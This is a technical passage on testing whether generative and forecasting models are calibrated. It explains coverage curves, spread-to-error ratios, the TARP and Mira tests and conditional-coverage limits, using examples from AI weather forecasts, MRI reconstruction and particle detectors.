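For a nominal level of 90%, the central interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model's draws. Coverage is how often the outcome falls inside the interval. The checker measures it at several nominal levels and plots coverage against nominal level. If the draws match the true distribution of outcomes, the curve follows the diagonal. The table gives the coverage for normally distributed outcomes when the model has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

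| Nominal level | Half the true value | 10% too small | Twice the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 46% | 82% |
| 80% | 48% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 67% | 92% | over 99.9% |

For a normally distributed outcome, the true 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. The model's 90% interval extends only 0.82, so it contains the outcome 59% of the time.

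A small K distorts the coverage curve. The range from the smallest to the largest of K draws should contain the outcome with probability (K − 1)/(K + 1), because only the two outermost ranks fall outside it. With 50 draws this is 96.08%, so weather papers often report that level. Many software packages treat the smallest draw as the 0th percentile and the largest as the 100th, and interpolate between them. With this rule, a perfect model's "90% interval" covers only about 86% of outcomes with 50 draws and 83% with 25. Treating the k-th smallest draw as the k/(K + 1) quantile largely removes this bias, but a 90% interval then requires at least 19 draws.

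### The spread-to-error ratio

Weather forecasters often summarise calibration in one number. The spread is the square root of the average variance of the draws, dividing by K − 1 within each case. The error is the root-mean-square error of the average draw. For a faithful model with variance σ², the outcome varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the average of K draws adds a further σ²/K. The squared error is therefore (1 + 1/K) times the squared spread, so

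ratio = √((K + 1)/K) × spread / error

should equal 1. Without the correction, a faithful model would score 0.82 with two draws, 0.95 with ten and 0.99 with 50. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025) credits the correction to Fortin and colleagues, and points out that a ratio below 1 can mean bias as well as too little spread.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still get the shape of the distribution wrong, as the normal model does in the two-valued example. Cases with large variance also dominate the ratio. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and the model gives 10 and 0.5. The ratio is 0.996, but the model's 90% intervals cover only 59% of the outcomes in the second half. *Xaurora* (2026) therefore groups grid points into 14 bins by their spread and compares spread with error in each bin.

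### How many cases the check needs

If the true coverage is c, the coverage measured on N independent cases has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/N). With 100 cases and a true coverage of 90%, this is 3 percentage points. A model with half the true spread would be easy to detect, but a measured coverage of 86% could well come from a model with the correct spread or from one whose spread is 10% too small. Telling these two apart with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 500 cases.

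The histogram is noisy too. With 100 cases and ten bins, a perfect model would have 10 cases in each bin, give or take 3. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) summarises the histogram with the reliability index, which adds up the absolute differences between each bin's observed and ideal shares. The index is about 0.64 for the model with half the true spread, but even a perfect model would average about 0.24 with 100 cases.

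Pooling pixels doesn't solve this problem, because pixels in one image tend to miss together. If a reconstruction is too bright in one region, all the pixels there are wrong for the same reason. With m pixels per image, the variance of the measured coverage is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent pixels would give, where ρ is the correlation between the misses of two pixels in the same image. For 100 images of 16,384 pixels each and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for 1.6 million independent pixels. Reducing it would take more patients, because higher resolution only adds correlated pixels.

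Weather data have the same structure. Kocsis and Baran tested wind forecasts at 9,246 stations on 79 days, which gave more than 700,000 forecast-observation pairs for each forecast horizon. They estimated the uncertainty of their scores by averaging over all stations and then resampling blocks of consecutive days.

### A forecast that ignores the input

The climatological forecaster described earlier passes all these checks on average, and its histogram is as flat as the ideal forecaster's. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that the two kinds of forecast differ only in the information they use.

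Kocsis and Baran built a climatological forecast for each station from its 50 most recent wind observations, and the forecast's 96.08% intervals had almost perfect coverage. The two 50-draw ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the physics-based IFS and the neural AIFS, both had strongly U-shaped rank histograms.

Any report of calibration therefore needs to include sharpness or a proper score such as CRPS, which separated the two simulated forecasters. At the real stations, however, climatology also had a better CRPS than both raw ensembles. The ensembles significantly beat climatology, up to 11 days ahead, only after Kocsis and Baran corrected them using the previous 60 days.

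Interval width is a simple measure of sharpness. The table shows wind speed results from *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), again at a nominal level of 96.08%.

| Forecast | Coverage | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 59.3% | 2.4 |
| EMOS-L, a statistical correction | 94.3% | 4.5 |
| DRN, a neural network | 95.4% | 6.0 |

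If the forecasts were unbiased and roughly normal, the raw ensemble's spread would be about 40% of what it should be. EMOS-L seems the best choice here, with nearly the right coverage and much narrower intervals than DRN. But at locations without observations, EMOS-L's coverage falls to 81.7%, while DRN's stays at 95.4%.

### What the checks find in AI weather forecasts

Averaged over the globe, recent AI ensembles have roughly the right spread. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports a spread-to-error ratio near 1, though the spread is too narrow for much of the first 200 hours. *U-Cast* (2026) reports ratios above 0.85 for nearly all variables when it combines several separately trained networks.

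Rainfall forecasts are harder to calibrate. A radar forecasting model in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) has a spread-skill ratio of about 0.43 with 16 draws. Correcting for the finite number of draws raises it only to 0.44, so larger ensembles, which the paper suggests as one possible remedy, would barely help. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a diffusion model with one trained on CRPS. The CRPS-trained model is much closer to calibrated, but its spread is still too narrow for rainfall and radar reflectivity.

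Models trained on a proper score can still be overconfident. One reason, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), is that the model learns a spread to match its errors on the training data, and its errors on new data are larger. During training, the team switches off the same random units for all draws at a given step. When forecasting, they switch off different units for each draw, which widens the spread.

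*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) also finds overconfidence in neural networks that imitate physics simulations. Depending on the problem, 90% intervals cover 43% to 87% of outcomes for models trained on CRPS and 34% to 65% for models trained by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. In one problem, the CRPS model's shortfall grows from 17 percentage points at the first time step to 53 at the last.

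A well-calibrated ensemble can still be inaccurate. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned a network that forecasts directly from raw observations into an ensemble of 49 draws. The ensemble's spread-to-error ratio was 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead. The IFS had a ratio of 1.24 at one day, so its spread was too wide. But the new ensemble's CRPS was 71% higher (worse) than the IFS's at one day and 9% to 17% higher at ten.

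The IFS was underconfident in the comparison by Almeida and colleagues but strongly overconfident in the one by Kocsis and Baran. Almeida and colleagues averaged over six variables and used ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. Kocsis and Baran used only wind, measured at stations. Stations record local variation that grid cells average out, which probably explains part of the difference. A calibration result therefore applies only to the quantity and source of truth used in the test.

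### Choosing extreme cases by their outcome

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, found that the 90% intervals of three AI weather models mostly contain the actual outcome less than 90% of the time. One of the models, AIFS-ENS, had only 25 draws. If they computed its intervals with the common interpolation rule, even a perfect ensemble of that size would contain the outcome only about 83% of the time.

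They also found that coverage was worse on days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. But selecting days this way would make even a perfect forecast look overconfident. In the simulated weather example, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contain only about 60% of the highest 5% of outcomes, because outcomes that high are often well above the day's expected value. A fairer test would select days by what was known beforehand, such as a high forecast probability of extreme heat.

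Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, selected tropical cyclones that eventually reached winds of at least 64 knots. The AI model FGN predicted locations better than the IFS for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds and its rank histograms showed calibration errors. Selecting storms that became strong could explain part of the wind shortfall, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the IFS forecasts for the same storms were closer to the reference.

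### An overconfident sampler in a particle detector

*Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) uses simulation-based calibration to test diffusion samplers for a calorimeter, a detector that measures the energy of particles. When some of the detector's cells stop working, a sampler fills in the missing energies from the surrounding cells. Raj and Esha generated 1,000 events from a diffusion model and hid an 8 × 8 block of cells in each. Four samplers, all using that diffusion model as their prior, each produced 50 draws per event.

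The z-score for the average energy in the hidden block is the true value minus the mean of the draws, divided by the draws' standard deviation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these scores, and the average spread of single cells.

| Sampler | Mean z-score | Standard deviation of z-scores | Spread of single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGD | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.496 |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 0.433 |
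| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.495 |
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.497 |

The ideal standard deviation of the z-scores is usually given as 1. With only 50 draws, errors in the estimated mean and spread raise it to about 1.03 for roughly normal values, which matches DDNM's result. DDRM has the sharpest draws, but it is overconfident and tends to overestimate the energy. Its PIT histogram is mildly U-shaped and its coverage is below nominal. If its z-scores were normal, its 90% intervals would contain the truth about 80% of the time.

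GGD has a nearly flat PIT histogram when single cells are pooled, but its z-scores for the block's average vary too much. This can happen if the draws vary together across cells less than the true values do, which makes the spread of the average too small even when the spread of each cell is about right. Tests of whole images address this problem.

DDRM's overconfidence depends on a setting that controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. Raj and Esha used the default of 0.85. With the setting at 1, the histogram was strongly U-shaped, while at smaller values it became nearly flat and the bias also shrank.

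## Coverage tests for whole images

Rank histograms and coverage curves test one number at a time, so every pixel of an image can pass them while the image as a whole is wrong. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always both +1 or both −1, a model that picks each pixel independently passes every single-pixel check, although the pixels disagree in half of its images.

Maps of each pixel's standard deviation across the draws also cannot reveal a feature that the prior puts into every draw, as Dalal, Dai and Browning (2026) note in *The Information Content of Optical Intensity Interferometry*. They reconstruct images from telescope data that give the strength of each Fourier coefficient but not its phase, which determines where each wave pattern sits. For black holes, their prior is a diffusion model trained on simple gas disks with a dark hole in the middle. In one test image, gas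 in front of the disk hides the hole, yet every draw has a small dark point at the centre. The map shows almost no spread there, so a user would take the point to be certain.

### Highest-density regions

Zach and colleagues measured one form of coverage for whole images in their benchmark. It uses the highest-density region, the smallest region to which the model assigns a stated probability, so the checker needs the model's density q(y|x).

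Most image generators don't readily provide that density. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, has no usable formula for it. For a diffusion model, it requires a long calculation along the whole sampling path.

A wrong model can also pass this test. Remy and colleagues show that a normal model with the wrong mean still has perfect highest-density coverage if its spread is larger by the right amount. In the simulated weather example, where each day's outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, consider forecasters who predict a mean of wμ and a variance of 1 + (1 − w)². For any w, the difference between the outcome and the forecast mean has that variance over many days, so every region has the right average coverage. The ideal forecaster has w = 1, and the one who ignores the day's conditions has w = 0.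 A forecaster with w = −1 also passes, despite predicting warm weather when the conditions point to cold.

### How TARP works

TARP, short for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, needs only draws. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, replace the highest-density region with a ball around a point that the checker chooses. For each test case, the checker follows these steps:

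1. Sample K draws from the model for input x.
2. Choose a reference point r, which is itself an image.
3. Take the ball around r that just reaches the true outcome y.
4. Compute f, the share of the draws inside the ball.

Suppose a scanner records that two pixels sum to 10, the true image is (3, 7) and the reference point is (3, 4). The ball has a radius of 3. The five draws are (4, 6), (5, 5), (7, 3), (2, 8) and (1, 9), at distances of 2.2, 2.2, 4.1, 4.1 and 5.4 from the reference point. Two of the five are inside the ball, so f = 0.4, and this case counts as covered at every nominal level above 40%.

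After many cases, the checker plots, for each nominal level, the share of cases whose f is below that level. TARP is in effect a rank histogram of one number, the distance from r. A faithful model's plot follows the diagonal for the same reason that its rank histogram is flat.

The TARP curve differs from an ordinary coverage curve, which lies entirely below the diagonal when a model is overconfident. The table gives TARP coverage for a single normal outcome, with distant reference points that lie equally often on either side.

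| Nominal level | Half the true spread | Twice the true spread | Mean off by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 37% | 9% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 63% | 91% | 66% |
| 90% | 74% | 99.5% | 80% |

An overconfident model's draws tend to lie all inside or all outside the ball, so f is often close to 0 or 1. An underconfident model's draws surround the true outcome, so f stays near one half. A biased model gives nearly the same curve as an overconfident one when the reference points lie on both sides, but not when they all lie on one side.

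### The theorem and its conditions

Lemos and colleagues prove that a model is faithful if its TARP coverage is correct at every nominal level and for every rule that assigns a reference point to each input. The proof assumes that both distributions have continuous densities and that the model gives some probability to every outcome that can occur.

Very small balls show why this works. A ball around r that holds a small share α of the model's probability holds about α · p(r|x)/q(r|x) of the true probability. Correct average coverage therefore means that the ratio p/q averages to 1 over the inputs, for any choice of each input's reference point. Changing the point for only some inputs must leave that average unchanged, so the ratio for each input must be the same at every point. Since both distributions add up to 1, the ratio is 1.

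The conditions can fail in practice. In noiseless MRI, the possible images differ only in the null space, so their distribution has no density over the space of all images. For this case, Remy and colleagues measure distances within the null space.

### Choosing the reference points

The theorem covers every possible rule for choosing reference points, but a checker tries only a few. If the reference points do not depend on the input, a model that always samples from the prior passes the test. This happens because, pooled over all cases, its samples and the true outcomes come from the same distribution, and the reference points are unrelated to either.

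Lemos and colleagues tested the prior as a substitute for the posterior on 500 simulated cases, each with 50 noisy readings of a normally distributed number. The prior passed both highest-density coverage and TARP with reference points chosen independently of the readings. It failed TARP when they placed each reference point at the first reading plus a random offset.

The effect is large in the weather example. If the checker puts each day's reference point at μ, on average half of the ideal forecaster's draws lie inside the ball. Only a third do for the forecaster who ignores the conditions, because those draws are spread around 0 instead of μ.

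For images, the checker can make a reference point by computing a rough reconstruction from the measurement and adding noise about as large as the reconstruction's typical error, as Remy and colleagues do for training. The reference point must not depend on the true outcome. If the checker uses one of the model's draws as the reference point, it must leave that draw out of f, because a draw at distance zero is always inside the ball.

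Pooling results across reference points can hide errors too. The two-pixel model with independent pixels passes TARP if the checker spreads the reference points evenly over the square from −1 to +1. When a reference point's two coordinates have the same sign, one true outcome is the nearest of the model's four possible images and the other is the farthest. With ties broken at random, f is then below 0.25 or above 0.75. When the signs differ, the true outcomes rank second and third, and f is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each case occurs half the time, so the pooled values of f are exactly uniform.

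Reference points from an archive of real outcomes would reveal this model's flaw, because the two coordinates of those points always have the same sign. The model's coverage would be 50% at every nominal level from 25% to 75%. A separate curve for each group of reference points would also reveal it. Remy and colleagues warn of this general problem and average the errors of separate curves instead of pooling the shares.

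### Distance, scale and sample size

A faithful model passes with any distance, so the checker can choose one that suits the error they are looking for. Euclidean distance over a whole image is a common default, but a dark point a few pixels wide would barely change it. A distance over only the central pixels would detect the dark point in the black hole images, provided the test set includes enough images without a hole.

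If an outcome mixes units, so that one value runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, the second determines nearly the whole distance. Lemos and colleagues therefore rescale every value to run from 0 to 1. The checker should fix the scale in advance, because a scale computed from each case's draws would treat the true outcome differently from the draws.

With few draws the curve has steps. If K = 4, f can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so even a perfect model has 40% coverage at the 50% level. The number of cases usually limits the test more than the number of draws. With 100 cases, a perfect model's coverage at the 50% level has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Using several reference points per case reduces this noise somewhat, but each case still has only one true outcome.

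### What TARP detected

In their main test, Lemos and colleagues simulated normal posteriors with up to 1,000 dimensions. TARP put the faithful model on the diagonal and detected models whose spread was too small or too large. They also designed a biased model to pass the highest-density coverage test. Its mean lies too close to the centre of the range, and the error grows as the true value moves outwards. It passes because, over all the cases, the sizes of its errors match a faithful model's, and highest-density regions depend only on the size of an error, not its direction. TARP detected the bias because, when the true value is far from the centre, most reference points lie on its inner side, and the model's draws are closer to those points than the true value is.

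The result held with reference points drawn from several distributions, with one fixed reference point, and with either Euclidean distance or the sum of absolute differences. But all these tests used errors that TARP detects easily.

The most realistic test concerned gravitational lensing, in which a massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into a ring. The task was to recover a 16 × 16 pixel image of the distant galaxy from the distorted one. A normal prior allowed exact sampling. Over 500 simulated cases with 1,000 draws each, the exact sampler's coverage curve followed the diagonal of the coverage plot. The curve did not follow the diagonal for a diffusion sampler that approximates the term steering samples towards the measurement.

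### How Mira works

A TARP curve is awkward for ranking models, since two curves can leave the diagonal in different places. Sharief and colleagues therefore propose Mira (Mass in Random Areas), which gives each model a single number. The checker chooses a random centre and takes the ball around it that just reaches one of the model's draws. Then the checker counts how many of the other N draws are inside, calls that number n, and sees whether the true outcome is inside too. The score for this ball is

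- (n + 1)/(N + 2) if the true outcome is inside
- (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) if it is outside

With N = 8 and n = 6, the score is 0.7 if the true outcome is inside the ball and 0.3 if it is not. The Mira score is the average of these scores over many balls and test cases.

Each ball's score is the probability that a faithful model would give to what happened. Sorting the N + 1 draws by distance from the centre creates N + 2 gaps, n + 1 of which are inside the ball. If the model is faithful, the true outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps.

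For a faithful model, n, the number of the N draws that fall inside the ball, is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to N. If a ball holds a share p of the probability, the true outcome is inside with probability p and scores about p, or outside with probability 1 − p and scores about 1 − p. The expected score is about p² + (1 − p)², which averages to 2/3 over p from 0 to 1. With few draws, the expected average is lower, at (2N + 3)/(3(N + 2)). This is 0.633 for N = 8 and 0.660 for N = 50, so comparing the score from a small sample with 2/3 makes a perfect model look slightly wrong.

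### What the score can and cannot detect

With many draws, a model's Mira score depends only on its TARP shares. If a share f of the draws lies closer to the centre than the true outcome does, averaging over the ball's random radius gives

score = ½ + f(1 − f)

The score is lowest, at ½, when f is always 0 or 1, for example when the draws and the true outcomes never overlap. It would reach its maximum, ¾, if f were always ½. If f is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the score is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3.

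In the earlier table, the model with half the true spread scores 0.60, the one with twice the true spread 0.72, and the biased one 0.63. A score below 2/3 can therefore mean bias or too little spread. A score above 2/3 usually means too much spread, because the true outcome then lies near the middle of the draws. Sharief and colleagues got similar results with 1,000 simulated cases: 0.61 for an overconfident model, 0.69 for an underconfident one and 0.54 for a biased one.

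A faithful model scores 2/3, but an unfaithful model can also score 2/3 if its errors offset each other. Suppose a model has twice the true spread and its mean is 1.5 true standard deviations too high. The excess spread raises the score and the bias lowers it, leaving it almost exactly at 2/3. With all the reference points far below the outcomes, TARP's coverage at the 50% level would be 93%, so the miscalibration would be clear from its coverage curve.

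Mira also has the weaknesses of the shares it depends on. The two-pixel model with independent pixels scores exactly 2/3 if the centres are spread evenly over the square. In a test by Sharief and colleagues, a model that returned the prior scored 0.667 with independent centres and 0.541 with centres close to the measurement.

They also describe a stricter version that keeps only the balls containing the true outcome and checks the whole distribution of scores. They present it as sufficient for calibration, but it discards about half of the balls. It also tests only whether the shares are uniform, so the prior would still pass with independent centres.

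### Error bars and Mira's experiments

Sharief and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the score's uncertainty. They resample the test cases with replacement, recompute the score each time and report how much it varies. They also derive a standard error for a faithful model, √(1/(18L)), where L is the number of test cases.

That formula assumes one ball per case. If the checker averages many balls, each case contributes about ½ + f(1 − f), which varies much less, so the standard error is at most √(1/(180L)). Their experiments use 100 balls per case, but their error bar for 1,000 cases is 0.007, which matches the one-ball formula, so their error bars are probably about three times too wide.

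This matters most when there are few cases. A comparison of five diffusion samplers on undersampled MRI used only six scans, with 50 draws each. DPS, which Zach and colleagues call C-DPS, scored highest, at 0.58. That falls within the published band of 2/3 ± 0.096, so the score is consistent with a faithful model. It falls outside the narrower error of at most 0.03, which suggests that DPS is miscalibrated, though six scans are little evidence for ranking it against the others. On black hole images, all five samplers scored close to ½.

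A lensing test with 64 × 64 colour images, 16 cases and 64 draws per case had a known right answer:

| Prior | Noise level | Mira score |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.648 |
| right | wrong | 0.577 |
| wrong | right | 0.526 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.503 |

The correct model scored close to the 0.662 expected with 64 draws. Most distances ranked the models in the same order, but the largest difference at any single pixel ranked the model with both errors second. That distance depends on one extreme value out of 12,288, so it is a poor choice for images.

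Mira also separated two models that generate handwritten digits for a given label. A diffusion model scored 0.660, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and then decodes them, scored 0.572. Sharief and colleagues describe the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as insensitive here, but it also ranked the diffusion model first, with 0.010 against 0.022 for the autoencoder.

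### When TARP and Mira disagree

Remy and colleagues retrained an MRI model in several ways and tested each version with TARP and Mira. For TARP, they measured the average absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal. The version trained with the energy score had the smallest gap, but its Mira score still indicated overconfidence. Only the version trained with a loss based on TARP had a Mira score within the noise of 2/3.

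Two of the models above reverse in the same way, with distant reference points on one side:

| Model | Average gap of TARP curve | Mira score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread, right mean | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Twice the true spread, mean 1.5 standard deviations too high | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Errors at every level add up in the gap, whereas errors at different levels can offset each other in Mira. Something similar may have happened with the MRI model, although the two tests also used different reference points. For one of their other problems, Remy and colleagues suspect that their method's wider spread may partly compensate for a remaining error in the mean.

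When the tests disagree, the TARP curve is more informative than the Mira score. Anyone with the TARP shares can compute a Mira score by averaging ½ + f(1 − f) over them, so reporting both takes almost no extra work. Separate curves for different groups of reference points may show whether the problem is the mean or the spread.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish the model's draws from true outcomes. If its accuracy on new cases is about 50%, it has found no difference. When each input has only one true outcome, the classifier receives pairs, each made of an input and either its true outcome or a draw. Including the input lets the classifier detect a model that ignores it. In the weather example, the best possible classifier would identify about 65% of the pairs correctly when the forecaster ignores the conditions.

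The test needs no reference points or distance measure, but it needs enough cases to train the classifier and separate cases to test it. An accuracy of 50% may mean only that the classifier learned too little.

Sharief and colleagues argue that Mira is more sensitive. In one test, the true distribution had 50 independent values with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the model was normal with the same means and variances. A local classifier test, which examines one input at a time, found no difference. Mira scored 0.646, with an error bar of 0.025. The expected score for a perfect model with 100 draws is 0.663, so the gap is smaller than the error bar. Even if the true standard error is a third of that, the gap is only about two standard errors, so the evidence that Mira detected the difference is weak.

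In a second test, they rotated the draws by 40° around the peak of the posterior. Mira's score rose to 0.695, which they count as a detection. But the true posterior in this test is a round normal distribution, so rotating it around its peak should not change it. The classifier's accuracy also rose, from 0.527 to 0.593, with an error bar of 0.005. The rotated draws therefore probably differed from the posterior in some unexplained way, which the classifier seems to have detected too.

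On images, a classifier may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with spread, such as a slight blur in every generated image. High accuracy then proves that the draws are not exact samples from the true distribution, but not that they vary too little or too much. Running the classifier instead on a few quantities that matter for the decision, such as a lesion's volume and position, avoids most of this problem and needs fewer cases.

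## Errors that cancel across inputs

A test that pools many inputs checks only the average, so a model can pass it even if its spread is too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. For example, the weather forecaster who ignores the day's conditions gives a 90% interval that contains 90% of outcomes overall, but 96% on days when μ is between −1 and 1 and only 77% on the remaining days.

### Two inputs with opposite errors

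Suppose inputs A and B are equally common and the outcome y is a number between −1 and 1. At A the true outcomes cluster around 0, with density 0.9 − 0.8|y|. At B they cluster near the two ends, with density 0.1 + 0.8|y|. The model samples uniformly from −1 to 1 for both inputs, so its samples are too spread out at A and not spread out enough at B.

With the reference point at 0, TARP's 50% region runs from −0.5 to 0.5. It contains 70% of the true outcomes at A and 30% at B, which average to 50%. The average coverage is also correct at every other nominal level, because the two true densities average to the uniform one. Moving the reference point to 0.35 for both inputs changes the coverage at each input but not the average.

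| Reference point | Coverage at A | Coverage at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both inputs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 for both inputs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0 for A, 0.35 for B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The error shows up in the last row. A faithful model has 50% coverage at B wherever the reference point is, so moving the point at B alone could not change its average. Remy and colleagues use the same four coverages to explain this idea, which they call patching. They also show that letting the reference point depend on the input is not enough, because any single rule for choosing the points still produces one average in which errors can cancel.

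Patching works even when the checker doesn't know which inputs to separate, but it is inefficient when the checker does. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 cases at 80% power and the 5% significance level, whereas testing A and B separately takes about 50 cases each.

### The theorem behind patched rules

Remy and colleagues turn patching into a training loss called TARP-CvM, after the Cramér–von Mises distance. For each reference rule, F(α) is the average coverage at nominal level α, and the loss is

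D = average over rules of ∫ (F(α) − α)² dα

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Squaring each rule's error before averaging stops the errors of different rules from cancelling. They prove that D is zero if and only if q(y|x) = p(y|x) at almost every input, under three conditions:

- For every input, the true and model densities are continuous and positive throughout the same open set of outcomes.
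- At every input, the available reference points come arbitrarily close to every possible outcome.
- The rules include every patch of two rules along a flat cut through the space of inputs, with one rule on each side.

The proof starts from the fact that zero loss makes the average coverage correct for every rule. Comparing patched rules then shows that, at almost every input, coverage doesn't depend on the reference point. Flat cuts are enough for this step because the averages of a function over all half-spaces determine the function. Finally, if coverage is the same around every point, the true and model densities must be equal.

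Remy and colleagues divide the cases with a random hyperplane and give every case on the same side the same random displacement from its rough reconstruction.

The theorem concerns exact coverage, which a checker could know only from unlimited cases. With N cases, the simple estimate of the integral averages 1/(6N) even for a faithful model. For 100 cases that is 0.0017, which is larger than the patched rule's true value of 0.0013 in the example. Remy and colleagues train with the simple estimate, but they also give an unbiased one, which is better for checking.

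### Why nobody can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that a useful guarantee of coverage at each input is impossible without assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result. It has four premises:

1. The method builds its intervals from a finite number of cases.
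2. The inputs are continuous, so no exact input value has a positive probability.
3. The intervals have, say, at least 90% coverage at almost every input.
4. This holds whatever the distribution of inputs and outcomes.

A method that satisfies all four premises has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. A finite dataset almost certainly contains no case with exactly the new patient's input. Outcomes very close to that input could follow any distribution without affecting the data, so an interval that is valid for every distribution has to allow for any value. A method that returned the whole number line 90% of the time and nothing otherwise would satisfy the premises but be useless.

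Barber and colleagues then weaken the third premise by asking for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, rather than at every input. A method with 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if the 0.5% of patients it misses all belong to a single group of 10%, that group's miss rate is 5%. For a normally distributed outcome, however, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% one. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can give the same guarantee with narrower intervals. Narrower intervals are possible if the guarantee covers only a limited collection of groups, such as patients who are similar by a chosen distance measure.

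### Calibration for each input as a testing problem

These results concern building regions with a guarantee, whereas a checker wants to detect whether a finished model is wrong. The checker can turn this into a standard problem by combining real outcomes and model draws in one dataset and labeling each "real" or "drawn". The model is faithful exactly when the label gives no further information about the outcome once the input is known, a property called conditional independence.

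Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when the input is continuous, any test whose false alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any violation, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if all values are bounded.

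The proof encodes one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose an input of 0.3172 comes with an outcome of 7.25. Changing the input to 0.31720000725 makes no practical difference, but the input now determines the outcome, so the label can add nothing. If every case is changed this way, conditional independence holds exactly, although the data look the same. A test that rejected the original data more than 5% of the time would also reject the altered data more than 5% of the time, which would exceed its allowed false alarm rate. The full proof adds a little noise so that the altered data still have a density.

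Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, extended the result to two separately collected datasets, each with its own inputs and a sample size fixed in advance. The extended result therefore applies when comparing outcomes between two hospitals after allowing for differences in their patients.

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. Their false alarm rate approaches 5% for each distribution as the data grow, but faster for some distributions than for others. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that for any such test, some violation has an eventual detection rate barely above the false alarm rate. Sutherland also constructed a test of this kind whose eventual detection rate is above the false alarm rate for every violation and reaches 100% for violations above a chosen size.

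### Which assumptions restore a test

A checker who can run the model has an easier problem than the one in these theorems, because one of the two conditional distributions is known. Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence is testable in this case. The hidden-digit argument fails here because it replaces the data with a distribution in which the input determines the outcome. The model's draws do not follow that distribution, so a test that rejects the model on such data is not raising a false alarm.

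Other assumptions help when nobody can sample either distribution at a chosen input:

- If the input takes only a few values, such as the scanner type, the checker can run an ordinary test for each value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this case alongside the impossibility theorem.
- If the outcome distribution changes slowly with the input, the checker can treat similar inputs as equal. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) uses this assumption to group inputs into bins and shuffle the data within each bin.
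- If one variable is known to rise with the input, as a risk may rise with age, *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) shows that this shape alone can be enough.
- If the average of each variable at every input is known, *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) gives a valid test that can detect violations.

Even with access to the model, passing a test does not prove that the model is calibrated at each input. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into a million bands. In each band, a coin toss has decided whether the model's 50% region covers 70% or 30% of outcomes. With 1,000 cases, there is a 61% chance that no two fall in the same band. If none do, the hits and misses look like tosses of a fair coin, so no test can distinguish this model from one that is calibrated at every input.

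Assuming smoothness rules out this example. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) find in *T-Cal* that a classifier's miscalibration can be detected only when the true class probabilities change smoothly enough with the predicted ones. Smoothness seems reasonable in most respects for medical images, since slightly more noise should barely change the range of plausible outcomes. It can fail when a hospital changes scanners or protocols, but the checker usually knows about these changes and can test each period separately.

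### Coverage in groups chosen beforehand

The simplest check is to measure coverage separately in several groups of cases. The checker should choose the groups before seeing the results and define them by what was known before the outcome. Three kinds are useful:

- known categories, such as hospital, scanner or age group
- the model's predicted spread, for example ten equal groups from the narrowest draws to the widest
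- the difficulty of the image, measured from the input, such as its noise level or the share of MRI coefficients that the scanner skipped

Grouping by predicted spread can reveal a model whose narrow spreads are too narrow and whose wide spreads are too wide. It cannot reveal the forecaster who ignores the conditions, because that forecaster predicts the same spread every day. Grouping by the conditions does reveal this error, as the coverages of 96% and 77% above show.

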